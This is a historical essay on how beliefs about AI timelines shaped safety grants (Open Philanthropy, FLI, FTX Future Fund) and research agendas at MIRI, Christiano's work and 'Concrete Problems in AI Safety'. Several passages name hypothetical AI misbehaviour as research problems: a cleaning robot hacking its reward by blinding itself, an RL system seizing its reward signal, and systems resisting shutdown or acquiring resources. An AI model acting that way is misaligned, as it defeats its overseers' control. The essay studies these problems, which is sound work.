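Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who is now at the French research institute Inria, doesn't argue about dates. When Cerf (2026) asked him about superintelligence in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview published that same month, Jordan called it a "science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but he thinks it does great harm when it becomes the main way society talks about AI. He described the young AI company employees who raise the alarm as naive, and said that many of them aren't really engineers. He discounts these critics partly because they are too young, whereas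 Krueger's colleagues had discounted Russell because he belonged to an older school of AI, but neither objection depends on how far away AI is.

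## Grant records

Grant records are better evidence of priorities in AI safety than surveys or memoirs, because a grant commits money, not just an opinion, on a known date, and some funders publish their reasons. But the records leave out proposals that funders rejected and proposals that nobody wrote because no funder seemed interested. A year with few safety grants could mean that funders saw no urgency or that they had nobody to fund.

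Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the most informative case because it explained its decisions at length. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

| Date | Funder | Sum | Recipient | What the funder said about timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Peter Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell | $323,000 | Singularity Institute | No reasons in the tax filings |
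| 2010–11 | Peter Thiel | $250,000 | Singularity Institute | No reasons in the budget notes |
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | $10 million | Future of Life Institute | Serious danger within ten years at most |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | $1.2 million | Future of Life Institute | Largest risks probably at least a couple of decades away |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $5.6 million | Center for Human-Compatible AI | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years |
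| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | As above |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | OpenAI | As above |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million over three years | MIRI | As above |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Up to $1.5 million per prize (offered) | Essay writers | 20% chance of AGI by 2043, 60% by 2100 |
| 2023 | US National Science Foundation, with Open Philanthropy | $20 million | University researchers | No date |

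### The Singularity Institute's donors

The Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, depended on a few large gifts. *SIAI*, a 2011 review of its tax filings posted on LessWrong, found that three people gave $323,000 in 2007, most of that year's donations. According to GiveWell's (2011) notes from a conversation with the institute, it was spending about $500,000 a year and had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total.

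There is little evidence that these donors expected AI soon. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, watched Thiel speak at the institute's annual conference and came away thinking that Thiel disagreed with the institute's views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Karnofsky thought he might be giving because he liked the conference. Karnofsky was guessing as an outsider, but his account is a reason not to infer a donor's timeline from a gift.

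Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, explained his reasons in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of a phone call and emails. He accepted that there was an "unknown gap" before anyone might need the institute's work. But he compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, because he put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" at 10% or more, and he thought doing nothing would be much worse than starting at a less than ideal time. This argument required a fair chance that AGI would arrive this century, but not a short median timeline.

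The dates of gifts can also depend on when donors become rich. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists everyone who has given it at least $500,000. Besides Thiel's foundation, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, the list includes anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2026. Ethereum's price rose sharply in 2017 and 2021, which may explain the timing of some of these gifts better than any change in beliefs about AI.

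### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky didn't dismiss AI risk in these years. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he called it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion, but he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good use of a donor's money. He gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong in 2012.

He had three main objections. He thought that an all-powerful AI built to pursue "Friendly" goals would still lead to disaster more than 90% of the time, because nobody could test the theory behind it before switching it on. He also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out, and a tool, which shows that action to a person instead, the way Google Maps suggests a route. He thought that if people could build AGI as a tool, it would be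 much safer, and they could use it to solve the remaining safety problems.

His third objection was that the future would probably look nothing like the institute's scenario. Narrower AI tools might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He had told Tallinn that the work seemed "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

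Karnofsky raised the date of AGI only in a short list of lesser doubts. He wrote that it wasn't clear whether AGI was "imminent enough to be relevant", but that if the items on this list were his only objections, he would find the institute's case strong enough to justify investment. Long timelines were therefore not what stopped him from recommending a grant. The evidence for this is unusually direct, since he wrote it at the time and had no reason to play down an argument that supported his conclusion. His third objection, that today's work won't fit the AI that eventually arrives, is the second premise of the "too early" argument.

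Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22% of that year's budget, and he thought it had few impressive achievements or endorsements. He suggested that donors who cared about the cause save their money for better organisations in future. He already considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising area, so the lack of a GiveWell recommendation in the grant record doesn't mean that GiveWell didn't care about the problem.

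### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then a new volunteer-run organisation, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It polled them on when human-level AI would arrive, and the median answer was 2045, about the same as in the expert surveys of 2012 and 2013. An open letter that followed called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It described AI research as "progressing steadily" and gave no date for human-level AI.

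Even Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed, but GiveWell wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that it did not know what such signatures meant. If signers did support research on losing control of AI, GiveWell saw that as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about the problem, GiveWell found that worrying too, because the people best placed to examine it weren't doing so.

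Musk pledged $10 million to FLI days after its open letter came out. Of the early funders, he best fits the view that beliefs about timelines shaped funding. In a comment that appeared briefly on Edge.org in November 2014, he put the risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. Few AI researchers would have agreed with him. But he also said he was giving because leading researchers had called safety important, so the letter may have mattered as much as his timeline.

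FLI then invited proposals, and GiveWell reports that over 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million, more than 50 times AI Impacts' estimate of global spending on the problem in 2014. In July, FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, including work on teaching AI systems human preferences, getting them to explain their decisions, and keeping weapons under human control. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge.

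Hundreds of research teams were ready to propose safety work within months of someone offering to pay for it, although there is no sign that their timelines had just shortened. This is what the pretext reading predicts. The applications may overstate the demand, however. FLI's topics were broad enough to include economics, law and the verification of ordinary software, so some applicants could have relabelled existing work, and the total requested may differ from what they needed. Still, about seven in eight applicants received nothing, so a list of grants doesn't show their interest.

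### Why Open Philanthropy changed its mind

Karnofsky described his change of view in a long 2016 document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. When he first heard about AI risk in 2007, he accepted that powerful AI was possible and need not be friendly. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments, so he assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to explain.

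He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. In June 2014 he wrote that he was trying to find out whether the lack of activity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now", and that he guessed it didn't.

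Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out soon afterwards. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but Russell agreed with its central concern, and the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky. None of the critics made Karnofsky's argument about tools and agents. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist. By early 2015 he believed that the risk was real and that no academic field was responsible for studying it.

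Karnofsky had treated researchers' silence as evidence against the risk, then found that it mostly reflected a lack of engagement. This change did not involve a new estimate of when AI would arrive. His account relies partly on memory, but the posts from 2012 and 2014 support it. It also suggests how neglect can sustain itself, since researchers ignored the problem and at least one major funder took their silence as a reason not to fund work on it.

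Karnofsky then worried that Musk's gift had met the need for funding. But after following FLI's review, Open Philanthropy concluded that there were more good proposals than FLI could afford, and it added about $1.2 million. GiveWell published its page on the cause the same month. It wrote that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and acknowledged that early work might prove redundant because others would do the important work once the risks were closer.

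Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making its first AI safety grant while it still considered the main danger fairly distant. Many experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey saw a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years. A mature research field might have to exist years before such AI arrived, and building one could take a long time. Work on long-term problems might also help with nearer ones, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

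### A 10% chance within 20 years

During 2015 Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon advanced AI might arrive. The following May, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI need not match people at everything, so in most respects it is easier to achieve than human-level AI. He was moderately confident in the 10% estimate and highly confident that the chance was at least 1%.

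Karnofsky based his estimate mainly on detailed conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the abilities that AI still lacked and discussing how researchers might develop them. He says he could have given a much lower figure if the list had been longer and more varied, or if the three had judged the odds differently. He put less weight on surveys because he thought most respondents answered without much thought.

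The three were also close friends of his from GiveWell and effective altruism circles, and he acknowledged the danger of an echo chamber. The influence may therefore have run the other way, with his social circle shaping his timeline. But friendship alone hadn't been enough earlier. Amodei had joined the 2011 call with Tallinn, and at the time he thought the institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened.

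AI researchers had made overconfident forecasts before, and Muehlhauser (2016), who had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources to see how much this history should count against new forecasts. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate it. In the best-known example, a 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting that machines would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other serious errors. But some of the optimism was real. In Michie's 1972 poll, 27% of respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years.

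After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier failures had embarrassed the field. The boom of the early 1980s centered on commercial programs for narrow tasks. Karnofsky concluded that Open Philanthropy might well have believed the bad forecasts of the 1960s, but that one period of hype was not a strong reason to discount forecasts made in 2016. His study removed an objection to spending money but did not give a reason to spend it. It also suggests that some researchers avoided short timelines partly to protect their reputations, because their field had once looked foolish.

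Karnofsky's forecast was not unusually early, since the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years. Yet most of them ranked work on Russell's problem below other AI research, while Karnofsky was about to make it a top priority. He said "at least 10%", so his actual estimate may have been higher, but judging by the published numbers, he and the researchers differed in what they thought a 10% chance justified.

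### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy judged causes by how many people they affected and how deeply, how little others were doing about them, and how much good extra work could do. In 2016, Karnofsky applied these criteria in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and explained where AI timelines mattered.

His estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years affected how important he considered AI risk, because he discounted the stakes by that chance. Other things being equal, AI risk would be more important than a problem certain to matter only if its stakes were more than ten times as great, or more than a hundred times as great at 1%, the lowest chance he considered plausible. He thought the possible effects of transformative AI were large enough to outweigh the discount. If the chance within 20 years had been negligible, he would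 still have made AI risk one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but he wouldn't have given it such high priority.

Karnofsky's view that AI risk was neglected had little to do with timelines. He saw a large AI field in which few people worked on the risks, and he thought its culture and institutions gave researchers little incentive to do so. His team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. Most of the 25 had not spent much time thinking about the risks.

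Tractability had been his biggest reservation for years. He had given a lot of weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much that technical work done at the time would become irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he now saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and the argument is weaker if AI arrives that soon. He had also learned of technical problems that he thought were worth working on "regardless of how long it will be" until such AI arrived. One was how to keep a reinforcement learning system from seizing control of its reward signal.

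Karnofsky's account is one of the clearest statements of how a timeline affected a funding decision. The timeline made the problem seem more important and easier to work on, which raised its priority, but he said he would have funded the cause anyway. He also thought transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away, so he was influenced by the chance that it would arrive early rather than by his median forecast.

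In 2016 Open Philanthropy had more money than it could easily spend on AI safety. Karnofsky found few "shovel-ready" grants that his staff could assess quickly, and said the cause would mainly take up senior staff's time. FLI had turned away most of its applicants, but many of them were academics proposing a single project, and Karnofsky was looking for people who would make safety their main work. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, defended growing the field as a goal. He wasn't sure it was the right strategy, but Open Philanthropy could at least measure its progress.

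### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy's forecast stayed the same through its next four large AI grants, so changes in the forecast can't explain the differences between them. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to set up Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, partly because a centre under a leading AI researcher would make it easier for others to enter the field. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2016 press report, states that FLI had helped to persuade Karnofsky to support the cause.

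MIRI, which had worked on the problem for much longer, got only $500,000 that year. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. It cited a very positive review of one of MIRI's results by an outside machine learning researcher. It was also funding more groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

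OpenAI received $30 million of the $41 million in Open Philanthropy's five grants from 2015 to 2017. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over a company that it thought might help build transformative AI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Being close to a leading developer makes more sense if such AI might arrive within 20 years than if it is a century away, so timelines may have affected where the money went as well as how much there was. But OpenAI was also building more capable AI, so it is hard to say how much of the $30 million counts as safety spending. Personal ties also complicate the case because Amodei had joined OpenAI by then, as Open Philanthropy disclosed in its explanation of the grant.

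### Later forecasts and a price on timelines

Open Philanthropy later funded much more detailed forecasts. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report that estimated how much computation would be needed to train a transformative AI, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, with a median of about 2050. Karnofsky summarised the report on his blog, Cold Takes, alongside others that Open Philanthropy had commissioned or written, including a projection of long-run economic growth that implied growth would explode between 2043 and 2065.

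These reports came too late to explain the grants of 2015 to 2017, and it is hard to link them to particular later grants. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast earlier, to about 2040. A funder guided mainly by timelines would have spent faster after that. But the amount of money available mattered more than the forecast for a while after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed three months later. Other funding disappeared with it, and Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its work on the long-term future while it reconsidered its standards.

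In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm, published its AI forecasts and offered prizes for arguments that changed them. It put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%. An argument that moved this estimate below 10% or above 45% would earn $500,000, as much as Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The fund explained that if it was wrong about AI, it could misdirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

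Few funders have said so plainly that a timeline could change their spending. However, the fund offered the same sums for large changes to its estimate of a 15% chance that AGI, if it came by 2070, would lead to a catastrophe through loss of control. So it treated the size of the danger as equally worth knowing. It did not say how much it would cut its spending if someone persuaded it that AGI was far off, and it collapsed before it could judge the entries.

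Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023. One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), multiplies the probabilities of many steps that would all have to happen. This method quickly produces low numbers, since ten steps with a 60% chance each give a total of 0.6%. It works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, because progress on one step often makes the others more likely. Open Philanthropy had spent heavily on the chance of early AI, but it gave one of the top prizes, worth $50,000, to an essay arguing that low interest rates showed financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

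### Public money and current sums

Governments were late to fund AI safety research. In 2016, Karnofsky knew of some interested government funders but thought they were heavily constrained. Public agencies had long funded software verification research, but most of it was not aimed at advanced AI.

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American computer science, opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to propose ways to build learning systems that people could trust to be safe, and they didn't need to have a view on when AGI would arrive. ChatGPT is unlikely to have prompted the programme, because the call for proposals came out about three months after ChatGPT's release and federal programmes usually take longer than that to plan.

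Private funding has grown well beyond its level in the 2000s. FLI had revenue of $21.3 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, about twice Musk's original gift. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI measures and forecasts AI progress, so not all of this is safety funding. The October grant is about 13 times what AI Impacts estimates the whole world spent on AI risk in 2014.

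## Research agendas and company records

Researchers usually choose which safety problems to work on, even when funders pay for the work. Their published plans can show whether they chose those problems because of when they expected advanced AI to arrive or what they expected it to look like.

### MIRI's changing plans

MIRI has been publishing such plans for more than twenty years. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, describes the main phases of its work in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024). The table compares most of these phases with what the institute and its staff said about AI timelines.

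| Period | Main work | Stated view of dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI quickly | A target of 2005 to 2010 |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning | Low confidence that human-level AI would come within a few decades |
| 2013 to 2016 | Mathematical theory of ideal agents | Probably decades away |
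| 2017 to 2020 | New engineering-heavy research, mostly unpublished | AGI before 2035 more likely than staff had thought |
| 2023 onwards | Policy and public communication | Median of nine years in a staff poll |

Since 2013, MIRI's AI timelines have shortened and its work has moved away from pure theory. This is consistent with timelines shaping research, but MIRI usually also gave other reasons for changing its research.

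### Theory meant to suit any date

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested four kinds of early work: theories of how an AI could keep its goals while modifying itself, safe ways to copy human brains into computers, models of AI risk, and better institutions for forecasting and cooperation. Four years later, the institute published a much narrower agenda.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) chose six topics. Four are about reliable reasoning: how a machine can model a world it is part of, how it should make decisions, how it should judge mathematical claims it has no time to prove, and how it can trust the reasoning of a more intelligent machine. The other two are how to build a machine that accepts correction and how to teach it what people value.

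The first topic shows how abstract the agenda was. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives the most weight to the simplest ones that fit its observations. This predictor is separate from the world it observes and receives information through a single channel. But a real machine runs on hardware inside the world, so it should consider only environments that contain it. Nobody had worked out which environments those are or how to rank them.

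Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter-than-human AI to be decades away, but thought the problems they proposed would be worth solving whether it came in ten years or a hundred. They also accepted much of one premise behind the argument that safety research was too early, writing that without a working design it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the work of aligning such a system. They therefore looked for problems that would arise with almost any advanced AI.

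Soares and Fallenstein wanted a foundation for general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could complete that search, but programmers now knew what their practical shortcuts should approximate.

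This is a good answer to the claim that no useful work can be done before advanced AI exists. It doesn't show that their six topics were the right ones, and they admitted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant. The agenda as written didn't depend on when advanced AI would arrive, but theory takes time to finish and apply, so it suited a researcher who expected to have decades.

### A second agenda for nearer AI

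In May 2016, half of MIRI's team began working on how to align AGI if it were built with methods like those of current machine learning. MIRI (2016) explained that deep learning had shown that relatively simple methods could be powerful and general. It listed eight problems, such as how to get a classifier to detect when its training examples don't settle a question. For example, a classifier trained only on tanks on cloudy days and other things on sunny days should ask for help when shown a tank in sunshine. Other problems included limiting side effects and removing a system's incentives to acquire resources or resist being shut down.

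In August 2016 slides on this agenda, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed among their assumptions that AGI might arrive within 20 years and that it was useful to focus on that case. In *New paper*, a post announcing the full agenda, MIRI likewise wrote that the work would help more if advanced AI was fairly near and developed fairly directly from existing methods. If AGI was a century away, there would be less reason to expect it to resemble the neural networks of 2016, and working on the agenda's eight problems would be a riskier choice.

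MIRI also chose the new topics because it expected they would make it easier to work with machine learning researchers, who had little use for its papers on logic and game theory. The other half of the team stayed on the old agenda, so the institute was planning for more than one timeline, as Cotton-Barratt had recommended.

The slides are also evidence against the view that nobody could yet do productive work. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that signals when it is uncertain, and they started from a 2008 framework called "Knows What It Knows". For each input, the true answer is a number y between 0 and 1. The learner can either estimate y or output "I don't know", in which case it receives the result of a coin flip that comes up heads with probability y. It fails if any estimate is off by more than a small margin ε, and it should output "I don't know" as rarely as possible.

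Michael Littman, one of the three people who devised this framework, said in 2017 that too many breakthroughs were still missing for anyone to work productively on loss of control. He could have defended this view by pointing out that the method works only when the correct rule is a simple linear one or one of a few possibilities, which is a long way from AGI. Still, people who wanted to start could find usable material in ordinary learning theory, including some of Littman's own work.

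### What MIRI did when its timelines shortened

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) is the best record of a safety group shortening its timeline and then changing its plans. Senior staff had reassessed how far off AGI was, partly because of AlphaGo. In a few months, fairly general methods with plenty of computing power had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best. Staff took this as a sign that AI needed fewer conceptual breakthroughs than they had thought. AGI was also attracting more money and talent, and leading companies openly named it as their goal.

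MIRI staff on average gave a "moderately higher" chance of AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, but as a group they still gave a medium-to-high chance that it would not arrive by then. Even this modest change led MIRI to put more weight on its relationships with groups such as OpenAI and DeepMind, because fewer newcomers would have time to become important. MIRI also gave more weight to research that could produce results in time and to scenarios in which AGI resembled current machine learning.

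This supports the distance reading, at least for people who already worked on safety. But MIRI said it had been moving in both directions anyway. For example, it had cut back outreach to the wider AI community after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) also says MIRI had been interested since 2015 in running several research programmes once it could support a larger team. The shorter timeline seems to have sped up changes that already had other causes.

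The research best suited to a short timeline was also going badly. In August 2016, MIRI gave much higher priority to two areas, tolerance of human error and specifying what people value, because of its machine learning agenda (MIRI, 2016). Its executive director, Nate Soares, scored each area's yearly progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He had predicted a 3 for both areas in 2016 but gave them a 1 and a 2, and he predicted a 1 for each in 2017. Work on logical uncertainty, part of the older theory agenda, had scored 5 two years in a row. By these scores, which counted only public results, MIRI was better at the slower, theoretical work.

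In a 2018 update, MIRI wrote that "haste is essential" and that many of its staff were somewhat alarmed by how fast machine learning was progressing. Yet it was looking for a replacement for gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors. Staff believed that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made those systems much more robust.

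MIRI's choice of this project depended more on whether it thought people could align systems built with the methods companies were already using than on its timeline. A short timeline alone would seem to favor work on those methods.

Timelines also affected what MIRI published. From 2017 it kept its exploratory research private, partly because publishing it might bring AGI sooner and leave less time for alignment. In 2018 it extended this policy to most new results. Some of its safety work after 2017 is missing from the public record because of this policy rather than neglect.

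By December 2020, Soares judged that the project had "largely failed". He explained in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given when they thought AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Someone who expected AGI in a century might have continued the work despite its slow progress.

Three years later, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Bourgon gives two main reasons: staff had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had responded better than expected to warnings of extinction. In a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6 years; one person estimated 52. As MIRI, the oldest safety institute, came to expect AGI sooner, it remained concerned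 about safety but moved some of its effort out of technical research.

### Christiano's case for known methods

Paul Christiano, who had a background in theoretical computer science, also took short timelines seriously but disagreed with MIRI about what to do. In November 2016 he argued that alignment research should focus mainly on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that people build without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%.

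Christiano was answering the second premise of the "too early" argument. He reasoned that if AGI might come from known methods, people may already know roughly what it will look like. Building it would fill in many details, but existing alignment ideas did not depend on them. Researchers would work faster with the real system, perhaps several times faster, but they would not suddenly learn how to proceed.

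He also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing which of several designs people will end up using. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on the design, and the most likely design has probability q. Researchers who choose that design have a chance q of working on the right one, so knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most 1/q times as valuable. If q is 20%, they lose at most a factor of five, which is a big loss but far from a reason to do nothing. The argument is weaker for someone like Littman, who would say that nobody has thought of the real design yet.

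The date still mattered to Christiano. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years than if it came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. If p is the chance of arrival within 15 years, the share of the work's expected value that comes from the early case is:

10p / (10p + (1 − p))

This share is about 71% for someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance, and still about a third for someone who gives it 5%. The calculation assumes the work is equally relevant in both cases. Christiano thought early AI was more likely to be prosaic, which would raise the share further.

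Longer timelines would have weakened Christiano's case but not defeated it, since he expected later systems to use many of the same techniques. He disagreed with MIRI mostly about feasibility. Some people there thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible. He replied that nobody had strong evidence for this, and that if it was true, the world needed to know early, because developers would then have to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

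### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Christiano was also one of the six people behind the agenda that did most to bring safety into mainstream machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrated five problems with an office-cleaning robot:

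- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects).
- It might switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to learn which objects to throw away, although it can't ask people about every one (scalable oversight).
- It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It might learn habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

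"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave no date for advanced AI. It said that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios", such as superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. This was a choice about presentation as much as a belief. Three of the paper's six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, had recently helped persuade Holden Karnofsky that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. They thought AI might arrive that early, but they helped write an agenda that readers could accept without sharing that view.

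The problems themselves were fairly similar to MIRI's. The table, based on a comparison that MIRI published that summer, gives the closest matches, some of which are rough.

| MIRI's 2014 agenda | MIRI's 2016 agenda | "Concrete Problems" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an AI's impact low | Impact measures | Negative side effects |
| Identifying ambiguity | Identifying ambiguity | Distributional shift |
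| Realistic world-models | Goals about the environment | Reward hacking |
| None | Informed oversight | Scalable oversight |
| None | None | Safe exploration |
| Decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning about smarter machines | None | None |

Four of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" have a counterpart in MIRI's machine learning agenda. The pure theory, which was the hardest part to connect with existing systems, disappears. According to MIRI, the two groups differed in the order in which they took up problems. Its theorists began with the long-term problems that were least understood and probably needed the most work, while Amodei and colleagues began with those most applicable to current systems.

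That choice changed the calculation for a researcher who expected AGI to be far off. Earlier, the case for starting now depended on P(20) × c, the chance that AI arrives within 20 years and that today's work carries over. Let S be the value of preventing harm from such AI, and b the benefit to systems that people already use. The value of the work is then:

b + P(20) × c × S

If safety research has enough immediate benefit, it is worth doing even for someone who sees no chance of advanced AI within 20 years. For example, Amodei and colleagues suggested an experiment to build a speech recogniser that can detect when it has misheard an accent, which would be useful immediately.

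They also gave researchers ideas to test. To prevent side effects, for instance, a designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the current state of the world and its starting state. But the robot would then resist all change, including changes that people made. A better version compares the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. This version also fails if doing nothing means letting go of a heavy box. A student can test ideas like these in a simulation and publish the results, which is much harder with a question about ideal reasoning.

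Later works suggest that the agenda was influential. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated worlds for testing agents. In one, an agent has to reach a goal without irreversibly changing its surroundings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces AI safety with the same list and robot. These works don't show that the agenda caused the field to grow. The surge in safety activity had already started in 2015, when Musk's money also arrived.

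Amodei and colleagues offered a possible explanation for why so few people had studied these problems earlier. A machine needs a complex environment to cause many side effects, and it may have to be quite sophisticated to cheat its reward dangerously. This explanation concerns the lack of such systems rather than how far off advanced AI seemed, although the two are related because the systems were missing when the technology was young.

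Early safety work can also become outdated as AI methods change. Amodei and colleagues mention a paper from more than 20 years before that called for ways to formalise Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that robots must not harm people. It dealt mainly with classical planning, an approach that machine learning had since largely replaced. Oren Etzioni, later a sceptic about early safety work, co-wrote the paper with one other researcher.

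Because the agenda appealed widely, an increase in papers on the problems it covers doesn't show that more researchers had come to worry about advanced AI, or that their timelines had shortened. Someone can spend a career on distributional shift without thinking about AGI. Littman, for example, praised the agenda but doubted that it would help with AGI.

### Companies that set out to build AGI

When DeepMind's founders planned to build AGI, one of them, Shane Legg, already expected it by about 2028 and ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got it to promise an ethics board. The small safety team formed afterward mostly studied learning agents like those the company was building. In 2017 the team produced AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tests that don't depend on when AGI arrives.

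OpenAI's origins are better documented because Musk later sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails released through the lawsuit and by OpenAI itself. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

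According to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to ensure that the technology belonged to the world. A month later he sent a fuller plan. The Tech Emails Files quotes its proposed mission, "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Altman added that safety should be a first-class requirement. The Decoder reports that Musk agreed to the plan, with himself and Altman among its five leaders.

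These emails are the best evidence for testing the opposing view that short timelines served mainly to justify building AGI first, and they partly support it. Altman believed that AI was coming and, instead of holding back, concluded that he should build it, much as Yudkowsky did in the 1990s when he feared nanotechnology.

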